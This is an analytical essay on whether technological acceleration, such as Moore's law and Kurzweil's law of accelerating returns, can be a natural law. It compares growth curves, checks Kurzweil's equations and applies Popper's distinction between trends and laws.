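# Can Technological Acceleration and Evolutionary Trends Be Natural Laws Without a Purpose in the Universe?

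## What it means to call technological acceleration a law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of electronic components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, usually stated as about every two years. It held for decades and became the standard example of predictable technological progress. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, treats it as part of a much older and broader pattern. According to his law of accelerating returns, evolutionary processes, first biological and then technological, increase order and capability exponentially. His critics answer that past doublings are a trend, which can stop, and that a guarantee of further progress makes sense only in a universe that somehow favours that outcome. The two sides largely agree that chips improved, but disagree about what, if anything, justifies the claim that this improvement, or some successor to it,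 must continue.

Moore's law began as a modest ten-year forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959 and had reached about 60, at least in the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) quotes him recalling that he "blindly extrapolated" this trend for another ten years. He projected 65,000 components by 1975, roughly what ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024, would produce. EEJournal points out that he had only five data points. The industry kept pace, but in 1975 Moore looked at newer chips and slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's entry on his article. The new rate multiplies the number of components by 32 over a decade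 instead of 1,024, yet people went on calling both rates Moore's law.

### Three curves that begin alike

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. If x is the quantity, x₀ its starting value and r the growth rate, then

dx/dt = r·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

In *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, the physicist Richard Jones imagines engineers who are told to make a device 20 per cent better every year. As long as they manage it, performance doubles every 3.8 years. It is six times better after ten years, 38 times after twenty and almost 1,500 times after forty. The doubling time stays the same throughout, and performance never becomes infinite.

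In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. The simplest case is

dx/dt = k·x², which gives x(t) = 1/(k·(T − t))

where k is a constant and T is the date at which the denominator reaches zero. Suppose x starts at 1 and T lies a hundred years off. Then x reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit inside the century. At year 100 the formula has no defined value, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

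An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve, with the ceiling written as K:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt))

While x is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. With a ceiling of 1,000, a starting value of 1 and a value of r that would double x every year without the ceiling, the logistic curve reaches 31 after five years and the exponential reaches 32. After ten years they reach 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen years 970 and 32,768.

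Extrapolation is difficult because the early part of a record may not show which curve it follows. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and at first grow by 1 per cent a year. The hyperbola has its singularity at year 100, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
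| 90 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.32 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 200 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |
| 500 | 148 | no value | 9.66 |

At year 20 the spread is under 3 per cent, smaller than the error in many historical series. The exponential and the S-curve are still hard to tell apart at year 90.

World population is a real case of the same difficulty. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula was roughly 179 billion people divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and it missed the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. They put the singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke about von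 Foerster's birthday, and the historian Alan MacEachern says the equation's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The day has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

According to Hart (2026), in *News just in*, the human population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach 2 billion, 48 to reach 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion in 2022. Demographers now expect a peak of about 10.3 billion late in this century. The same series therefore looked hyperbolic for centuries, then roughly exponential for two doublings, and may end up looking like an S-curve. The pattern changed because people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster's equation did not account for. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the doomsday date and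 expected some limit to intervene.

His curve was also not the only one that fit the data. The interactive model in *End of the world in 2026?* fits the population record reasonably well when slightly different settings move the singularity to about 2100. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a logistic-style limit and also fits reasonably well.

Jones applies the difference between the curves to the "technological singularity", the supposed date, around 2045 in Kurzweil's forecast, after which change is too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Steady exponential growth, as in Moore's law, has no singularity. Jones notes that a singularity requires the percentage rate of improvement itself to keep rising. Even that is not strictly enough, because the function e^(e^t) grows at an ever higher percentage rate and is still finite on every date. Jones does not find a rising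 rate absurd, since faster computers help engineers design better chips, but the engineering problems also get harder as the components shrink. During the industrial revolution, the rate of change rose and then settled at a higher level.

Physicists have often met theories that predict infinities, and they do not take the infinities literally. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, recalls the early model of the atom in which electrons orbit the nucleus like planets. Calculation showed that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, with the attraction becoming infinite at the end. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong and eventually replaced it with quantum theory. Hut adds that exponentials also have a range of validity, and he thought in 2017 that Moore's law was already saturating. A hyperbola fitted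 to a real quantity must therefore fail before T. This is not in itself an objection to Kurzweil, because his Singularity is a metaphor and does not require any quantity to become infinite.

### Has, will and must

Discussions of acceleration often run together three claims that need quite different support.

The claim that technological change *has* accelerated describes the past. Evidence can settle that claim once someone has decided what to measure, though Jones doubts that any single number can represent technological progress in general. The claim that technological change *will* keep accelerating is an extrapolation, which extends the fitted curve beyond the data. Such a forecast can be reasonable without being certain, and it can come true for reasons the forecaster never considered.

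Anyone who says that change *must* keep accelerating is claiming a law of nature, a general regularity that supports statements about cases that have not occurred. The physics of heat, for example, lets us say that a kettle left cold this morning would have boiled if someone had lit the stove. A trend alone does not support such statements. If a child grows six centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten, the trend is real, but it gives us no reason to expect the child to be three metres tall at forty. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that whole theories of history rest on mistaking trends for laws.

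Moore made only the claims about past and future. In the passage that EEJournal reprints, he expected the rate to hold roughly steady for a decade or more and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find a similar division among people who expect artificial intelligence to transform society, between "strong" believers, who think the transformation is inevitable, and "weak" believers, who think it is likely. Their example of the weak position is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the arrival of a "posthuman" condition depend on present trends continuing and on machines far more intelligent than people being feasible. He thought both conditions were probable but not guaranteed.

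### From Henry Adams to Kurzweil

The strong claim is more than a century old. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) used coal to measure progress. He roughly estimated that world coal output, counted as useful power, had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because each ton burned in 1900 supplied three to four times the power that a ton had supplied sixty years earlier. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

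A ten-year doubling is plain exponential growth. Adams went further, extending the acceleration back to 1400 and earlier, where he had no coal figures, and proposing a "formula of squares" as a law of mind, though he said any other formula would do as well. He still called the law "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and said nobody could expect it to slacken for human convenience. But in the same chapter he allowed that the mind might behave like a vegetable and reach its limits of growth.

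Five years later Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, dated the acceleration. He divided history into phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam, and supposed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. If the long religious phase had a value of 36 and the mechanical phase of 1600 to 1900 had a value of 1,296, the twentieth century would have a value of 1,296 squared, which on a graph is practically "a straight line to infinity". The length of each phase in years is the square root of the one before, so a mechanical phase of 300 years would be followed by an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the date would move to about 2025.

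The result of the arithmetic depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300, counted in years, gives an electric phase of about seventeen years, but the same period counted as 3,600 months gives 60 months, or five years. Fisher and Severini present the line that reaches infinity by 2025 as an extension of the law that Adams drew from coal, but the coal figures and the dates belong to separate arguments. Adams was also unsure what would follow, and thought that a very long stationary period was possible, as was human control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale".

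The word "singularity" entered later, through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's, and he gives only one sentence of context. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, is more specific. He wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached an absolute limit, though not one on technological progress itself. It had run out of the geographical and political room that had made its expansion safe.

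Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the term its present meaning. By his own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote a short piece about it for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. A decade later, in *The coming technological Singularity* (also circulated as *Technological Singularity*), Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, basing the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also quoted Ulam's report, but thought von Neumann had meant normal progress rather than superhuman intellect. As Fisher and Severini note, Vinge gave two causes besides the hardware trend, namely machines that improve machines and rivals who each fear that another will get there first. Kurzweil then extended the pattern beyond the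 computer industry, back to the formation of the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

### Purpose

A claim on that scale raises the question of whether the universe is developing toward a goal. Teleology means explaining a thing or process by the end it serves, as in "She sharpened the knife to cut the bread" or "the heart beats to move the blood". These examples concern the goals or functions of people and organisms. The history of the chip is full of such ordinary goals, as engineers wanted denser circuits and their employers wanted to sell them.

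A cosmic purpose would be a goal belonging to the universe or to history as a whole, and local goals do not add up to such a purpose. Couples had their own reasons for having children, yet for centuries the total population followed a hyperbola that none of them had in mind.

A process can also be inevitable without having a purpose. A dropped stone must fall, but it doesn't fall in order to reach the floor. Adams thought of his law this way, as an attraction like gravity that drew living things along regardless of what they wanted. Kurzweil, by contrast, calls the spread of order the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change and the Singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini conclude that he has turned an observation about computer hardware into the intrinsic teleology of the universe. Whether he needs such a purpose or merely likes the vocabulary depends on how he argues from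 the growth curves to the claim that acceleration is inevitable.

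## How Kurzweil derives accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his law from a claim about how evolution works, not by extrapolating Moore's data, and treats the chip industry as one example. He set out the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and gave the fullest list of premises in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a 2004 statement for the website Edge. Together, the two texts contain six premises.

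1. Evolution builds on its own results. The more capable methods that one stage produces help to create the next stage, so the process gains order (how well information fits a purpose, such as survival), and gains it exponentially.
2. Technology is an evolutionary process too, and carries on from biological evolution.
3. Success attracts resources. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself grows.
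4. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off.
5. When one method runs out, a new one takes over and starts an S-curve of its own.
6. The resources that feed the process as a whole are "relatively unbounded".

Kurzweil concludes that the speed, cost-effectiveness and general power of technology grow exponentially, and that they will keep doing so after any particular method reaches its limits.

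Kurzweil supports some of these premises better than others. He has data on rising investment and on methods that levelled off, mostly from computing and other information technology. He uses a small mathematical model to derive exponential growth from feedback, but he has to add an assumption about how strong the feedback is. His premise that technology and biology belong to one evolutionary process is a classification, and he asserts that resources are nearly unlimited without showing it. He observes that a new method arrived in four past cases in computing, and asserts that one will arrive in every later case. The long-range forecast depends most on this last premise.

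The feedback is real. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 computers were working out many details of their successors. Kurzweil sees the same process in biology. DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, and the animal body plans of the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, gave it a base for developing organs such as the brain. He then lists how long successive advances took: billions of years for primitive cells, tens of millions for the major changes of the Cambrian, hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*, a century or two for a major innovation around AD 1000, and a few years for one by 2001. How much speed-up such a list shows depends heavily on which milestones it includes.

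In the Edge statement, Kurzweil infers exponential growth from feedback in a single step. He argues that evolution can gain order because the tendency toward disorder applies to closed systems, and evolution is not one. He adds that evolution builds on the order it already has, and concludes, "Therefore, in an evolutionary process, order increases exponentially." The point about closed systems answers an objection from thermodynamics, but it shows only that order can increase. Building on earlier results is a reason to expect growth, but that growth need not be exponential.

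### The equations

A mathematical supplement to the 2001 essay tries to close this gap, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, solves the same model more cleanly. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. W is "world knowledge" about designing and building computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

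V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂·W, and so W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge available at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth with c₁c₂ as the growth rate, and speed grows at the same rate as knowledge. The 2001 version leaves out W₀ and counts only the knowledge accumulated since time zero. Read literally, it starts with no knowledge and never acquires any.

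The exponential comes from assuming that twice as much knowledge produces new knowledge exactly twice as fast. If the rate is proportional to W^a, each doubling of W takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. In Kurzweil's case, a is 1 and all doublings take equally long. When a is ½, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. More knowledge still speeds up the production of new knowledge, and the total still grows without limit, but in the long run it grows only as the square of time, and the percentage growth rate falls toward zero. When a is 2, the curve is the hyperbola.

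An exponent even slightly above 1 produces an infinity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) gives a solution in which, with the constant and the starting value both equal to 1, an exponent of 1.1 leads to a singularity at time 10 and an exponent of 1.01 leads to one at time 100. Plain exponential growth therefore requires an exponent of exactly 1, and the idea of a process that builds on itself does not imply that value.

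Kurzweil calls his linear assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. For example, better circuits, wiring methods and processor designs each raise speed by some factor. Moravec had already used this idea in a model with the same V and W, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In that model, each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. Even if a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers, speed grows exponentially, with W = t and V = e^t. Moravec calls this "a regular Moore's law". If computers do the research instead, then dW/dt = V. Starting from V = 1, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), so speed becomes infinite at t = 1.

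This is awkward for the derivation because steady human effort can produce exponential growth, while feedback can produce either exponential growth or growth to infinity, depending on a choice that Kurzweil presents as merely cautious.

His data also seemed to call for something faster than a plain exponential. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a scale that turns exponential growth into a straight line, and the result still curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil attributes the change to the money that success attracts. He therefore adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and lets N grow exponentially:

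N = c₃·e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂·N·V

With W₀ again as the starting value, the solution is

W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. It overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil also calls the corresponding formula in his 2001 essay a double exponential, but it has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to b^(cdt²), so its growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage. Kurzweil corrects this error in the 2005 appendix.

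A larger difficulty is that the equation for N doesn't match its premise. The premise is that spending rises *because* computing becomes more cost-effective, but in the equations spending rises at the fixed rate c₄ regardless of what computers can do. Kurzweil therefore assumes the second exponential instead of deriving it. If spending did depend on what computers can do, for example, if it were proportional to V, then dW/dt would be proportional to W² and the model would produce the hyperbola.

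In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil rejects that equation's infinity because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem to be finite, and because he thinks the trends to date match a double exponential. He then tries a growth rate of W + W·ln W, which again gives a double exponential. The extra term comes from an estimate that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n·log n, since each new user adds something for everyone, but by a diminishing amount. This is reasonable curve-fitting, but Kurzweil chooses the equation partly to suit the curve, so the equation is not independent proof that the curve had to take that shape. Extending the curve to 2049, when he expects $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of all human brains, is still extrapolation.

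### The next method

None of these equations contains an S-curve. Because c₁ is constant, a given addition to knowledge always adds the same amount of speed, which cannot be true within a single method if Kurzweil is right that methods level off. As transistors shrink toward a few atoms across, engineers keep learning about them but gain less speed from what they learn, so c₁ falls. (The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports an estimate that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.) Only a new method can raise c₁ again. Keeping it constant over a century therefore means assuming that a new method always arrives in time.

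Kurzweil defends this assumption with the history of computing. He counts five successive methods: electromechanical calculators such as those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He argues that as a method matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money moves toward one, which is generally already in use in some niche. For example, in the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still maintain a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

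Kurzweil accepts that each method's growth follows an S-curve but argues that growth across the series of methods is exponential. This is his answer to the common objection that every exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. But whether a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on when each new method arrives and how much it raises the ceiling, which the S-curves themselves do not determine. Suppose that each method has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last and that a new one arrives every 20 years. Performance then doubles about every two years on average. If the methods arrive every 40 years, the average doubling time is about four years. If they arrive every 20 years but raise the ceiling only tenfold, it is about six years. If the gaps lengthen or the improvements get smaller, growth slows even though a successor appears every time.

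Four changes of method are respectable evidence that a rich and competitive industry has been able to find successors to its old methods. Economic crises also barely disturb the trends Kurzweil describes. According to the Long Now Foundation (2005), which promotes long-term thinking and hosted a talk by Kurzweil, the dot-com crash does not show up on his curve of online sales, and he models the Great Depression as a weak cycle on top of a rising economy. Yet four cases from one industry are a small sample for concluding that "new paradigms always arise", as the foundation summarizes his view.

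In 2001 Kurzweil thought it obvious that the sixth computing method would be three-dimensional computing, perhaps with circuits made of carbon nanotubes, and he also mentioned optical, DNA and quantum computing. In an interview that he reissued in *celebrating* (2020), a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he adds that no computer company could stop improving its products and stay in business. He compares ethical controversies to stones in a stream that the water runs around. This is a good reason to expect people to keep looking for a successor, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will find one on schedule or that physics allows one.

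The claim about resources has a similar weakness. Critics compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws instead on its own growing order, which provides better tools, and on the "chaos" around it, which provides variety. In biology the variety comes from mutations and changing environments, and in technology from human ingenuity and changing markets. But computers also need matter and energy, which he omits here. He concedes in the same essay that their limits will become an issue "within a couple of centuries", and that growth could stop once intelligence has saturated the universe. "Relatively unbounded" therefore means that he expects the physical limits to be far off.

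Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, expects these limits much sooner. He put the internet's share of world electricity at 2 per cent and calculated that it would reach 100 per cent by about 2062. The date deserves little weight, because his figures rise by two percentage points a year while the stored data behind them are supposed to grow exponentially. He does not treat the limit as final, and writes that the Singularity could still come later if a new and more efficient kind of hardware arrives first. He therefore disagrees with Kurzweil largely about whether we can assume that the next method will arrive.

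### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil estimates that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The calculation assumes only that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If we count each decade at its final rate, the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40 and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total for the century is 20,460 years.

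Kurzweil does not show this sum, but his other figures fit it. The sum gives exactly 25 calendar years for the first century of progress, as the 2001 essay does. It also gives 10,220 years of progress for the first nine decades, close to the 10,000 that the Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity* reports him as saying.

This way of counting is too generous, because the rate reaches each decade's final value only on the decade's last day. If it rises continuously, the total is

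∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)·(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

and the first century of progress takes about 30 years instead of 25. For a figure that Kurzweil gives only as an order of magnitude, the difference hardly matters. His claim that the new century will bring about a thousand times as much change as the last one survives on either count, since ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024.

The unit of measurement is a more serious problem. *How Much Progress?*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), points out that doubling every decade means growth of about 7 per cent a year. If that rate had always held, the progress between 1992 and 2002 would equal all the progress in the million years before. Kurzweil can reply that he never claimed a ten-year doubling for the Stone Age, since he thinks the acceleration has itself accelerated.

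Kurzweil does, however, seem to apply the ten-year doubling as far back as 1900. In 2004 he put the twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, which is the total if the rate doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its closing rate. The 1990s then account for 10 of the 20 years, about as much as the previous nine decades together, which produced the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Such a ratio could be defended for calculations per dollar, but it is hard to believe for technology in general, and hard to test without an agreed measure of a "year of progress".

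### A century in eight hours

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that the doublings lead to absurdity. He starts from Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of another twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, by 2014, and then the same again in only seven. Kurzweil also puts the progress of the entire twentieth century at twenty years' worth. Bess keeps halving the interval, to 3.5 years, 1.75 and so on. After about 27 years he reaches the fifteenth interval, in which the world goes through as much technological change as in the whole twentieth century in roughly eight hours.

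But intervals that halve for ever are not what a fixed doubling time produces. The series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … never passes 28, so in Bess's version the rate of progress becomes infinite in 2028, and the growth is hyperbolic. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the time needed to complete n portions of twenty years each is

tₙ = 10·log₂(1 + 2n·ln 2)

The first four portions then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second takes about half as long as the first, which is why Kurzweil's rounded figures look like the start of a halving series. But the third takes about two-thirds as long as the second, and the ratio between successive portions keeps rising toward 1. The fifteenth takes about eleven months. Bess's calculation therefore matches neither the plain exponential claim nor the double exponential one.

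Steady doubling would still bring the eight-hour century after about 145 years. Calling that result absurd has little force against Kurzweil, because he already accepts such a conclusion. In his 2001 essay, he imagines scientists who have become a million times more intelligent and think a million times faster, and he says that an hour of their work would yield a century of progress.

Bess's example of a nuclear chain reaction is stronger. The number of splitting atoms keeps doubling until the reaction uses up its fuel or blows it apart, and Bess expects every exponential process in the physical world to exhaust or disrupt itself in a similar way. Kurzweil agrees that each separate method will reach a limit, but he needs a reason beyond the arithmetic of doubling to think that the series of methods will last through this century.

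### The 2024 version

The 2020 collection repeats the 2004 premises unchanged. Four years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil states the law more briefly and narrows it to information technologies, which he says become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He keeps 2045 as the date of the Singularity. He also keeps the wider story, which now runs through six epochs, from the first atoms to a future in which intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computing material.

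Kurzweil's recent figures show slower growth than his earlier work predicted. In his new book, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. Over roughly eighteen years, that means doubling every sixteen months, which matches the figure he gives elsewhere in the book. In 2001 and 2004 he had put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to keep shrinking. The double-exponential formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines, which he published in both 2001 and 2005, implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The new book's introduction describes the record since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, where he had earlier seen an upward curve. An 11,200-fold improvement is still remarkable, but a plain exponential would produce it, so it does not support the premise that the growth rate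 itself keeps growing.

The next method is also late. In 2001 Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when Moore's law ended, no later than 2019. In 2024 the transistor's physical limits and the technologies that will succeed it are both still in the future, and he writes that the trend "can be expected to continue" beyond them. In the book's introduction, he also writes that life will change profoundly for the better by 2045 if people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges along the way, but that if they fail, "our very survival is in question".

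## The difference between a law and a trend

Kurzweil's forecast depends on two kinds of claim, that certain conditions produce exponential growth and that those conditions will last. Karl Popper built much of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) on the difference between them. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history has laws of development from which we can predict its course. His chief target was Marxism, but in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he traces historicism partly to "the habit of confusing trends with laws" and gives technical progress as his example of a trend.

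### Laws have conditions

For Popper, a law covers every case of some kind, wherever and whenever it occurs, while a statement of a trend covers one stretch of history. He explains how a law works with the example of a thread, in a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*. Every thread of a certain structure breaks under a load of more than one pound, so a thread of that structure will break if someone hangs two pounds from it. Predicting this requires both the law, which is the general statement about threads, and the initial conditions, which are the facts about this thread and this weight.

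A forecast of continued growth has the same structure:

- Law: whenever conditions C hold, growth follows.
- Condition: C will hold until year T.
- Forecast: growth will continue until year T.

The trend is the record of growth up to now. It may be evidence for the law or the condition, but it can't replace either.

Chip design shows the difference. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k, it switches k times faster and uses 1/k² of the power. It also takes up 1/k² of the area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Over the next three decades clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose more than a thousandfold. In the mid-2000s chipmakers found that they could not lower the voltage much further without the transistors leaking current, and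 clock speeds have risen only slowly since. Dennard's rule is still true, but the trend ended because the rule's conditions no longer held.

Popper accepted that trends can be explained. He wrote that an explained trend lasts as long as its conditions do, and that those conditions may themselves be trends. For example, Marx saw a trend toward the accumulation of means of production, which Popper said we should hardly expect to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought the central mistake of historicism was believing in "absolute trends", which continue whatever the conditions. His remedy was to keep trying to imagine what would make a trend stop. He thought historicists were bad at this because they could not "imagine a change in the conditions of change".

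Kurzweil passes part of this test, since he names conditions and accepts distant physical limits. But he treats the next computing method as certain to arrive.

Popper also argued that scientists need new cases to test a universal law, and the evolution of life on Earth, or of human society, has happened only once. It obeyed many laws along the way, such as those of mechanics, chemistry and heredity, but a description of its course is a single historical statement. Similarly, someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would turn into a butterfly.

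This argument is strong against laws about technology as a whole, since we know of only one technological civilisation. It is weaker against laws about particular technologies, since there are thousands of technologies to study. An economist who finds a rule about falling costs in aircraft can test it on solar panels. The argument also doesn't cover a process whose parts we understand. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant, though nobody has seen it do so, because they have observed other stars and know how hydrogen fuses inside them. Kurzweil attempts something similar when he derives growth from feedback, so the fact that history has happened only once is not enough to refute him.

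### Why astronomers can predict eclipses

Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and historicists took these unconditional predictions as a model for the social sciences. In an essay in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper replied that historicists had misunderstood how astronomers make them. Most scientific predictions are conditional: if X takes place, then Y will take place. An eclipse forecast has the form "Y will take place", which Popper calls a prophecy. It is legitimate because astronomers derive it from conditional laws of motion and a statement that the conditions hold for the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. They can be sure of the conditions because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It is far from other stars, its bodies keep to their orbits, and the same arrangements recur. Popper thought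 such systems were rare in nature and was certain that modern society was not one.

The computing industry depends on electricity, export rules and a small number of very expensive factories, so it is not isolated. For several decades, though, it was recurrent in a limited way, because much the same companies repeated the previous step at a smaller size with each generation of chips. This helps explain why Moore could reasonably forecast ten years ahead in 1965, but it does not support a forecast that runs past the point where engineers can repeat the step.

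Popper's requirements are stricter than necessary. A cup of coffee cooling on a table does not repeat itself, yet we can predict roughly how warm it will be in half an hour. A forecaster needs a law and good reason to think its conditions will last, and isolation and repetition are only two ways of getting such a reason. Even eclipse forecasts have a limited range. The Earth's rotation slows irregularly, so astronomers are less sure which countries will lie in the Moon's shadow several thousand years from now.

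### Forecasting without the discoveries

In the preface to the 1957 book, Popper added an argument he thought more powerful. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because anyone who could set out next century's discovery today would already have made it. A society therefore cannot predict its own history, so far as that history depends on new knowledge.

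Popper limited his own conclusion in the preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by allowing that economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. This exception does little to defend forecasts of technology from his argument, because the speed of computers depends heavily on new knowledge. The same blog raises the question of how Kurzweil would respond to the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

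He could answer that he does not need to. Moore made his ten-year forecast without describing how engineers would fit more components on a chip. Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery, and a forecaster can sometimes estimate a cost or a speed without knowing that content. A life insurer does not know which customers will die next year but has a good idea how many will. Vinge relied on the same distinction in 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, he was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen, and wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important".

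The insurer can ignore individuals because there are so many of them and because the causes of death change slowly. Improvements within one computing method are somewhat similar, since thousands of small ones add up and few matter much individually. The four changes of method differ because each depended on particular inventions. Forecasting the price of computing across the next change means predicting that someone will find a suitable method in time, without predicting which one. Such a forecast is logically possible, so Popper's argument does not refute it, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the insurer's forecast.

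Most people also want to know more about the future than the price of a calculation. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the Singularity on the border between what Popper called "technological prediction" and what he called "prophecy". In Popper's example, a forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, while a forecast of what a shelter needs to survive it is a technological prediction. The Singularity is hard to place because it is supposed to be both a product of human ingenuity and beyond human understanding. Someone might correctly forecast calculations per dollar in 2045 without knowing any of the discoveries behind them. But forecasting how people will live in 2045 would require knowing some of those discoveries, and Popper's argument holds for that kind of forecast.

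### Turning a trend into a law

Marx's defenders thought that Popper had attacked a position Marx did not hold. The philosopher Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx had not confused trends with laws, and that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development cannot exist or cannot be known. Marx devoted a whole chapter to the influences that counteract his law of the falling rate of profit, which suggests that he did not see it as an unconditional trend. An earlier critic, in *Historical Laws* (1959), often wondered while reading Popper's book who had ever held the theory that Popper was so efficiently destroying. These replies may defend Marx, but they do not change the distinction between laws and trends.

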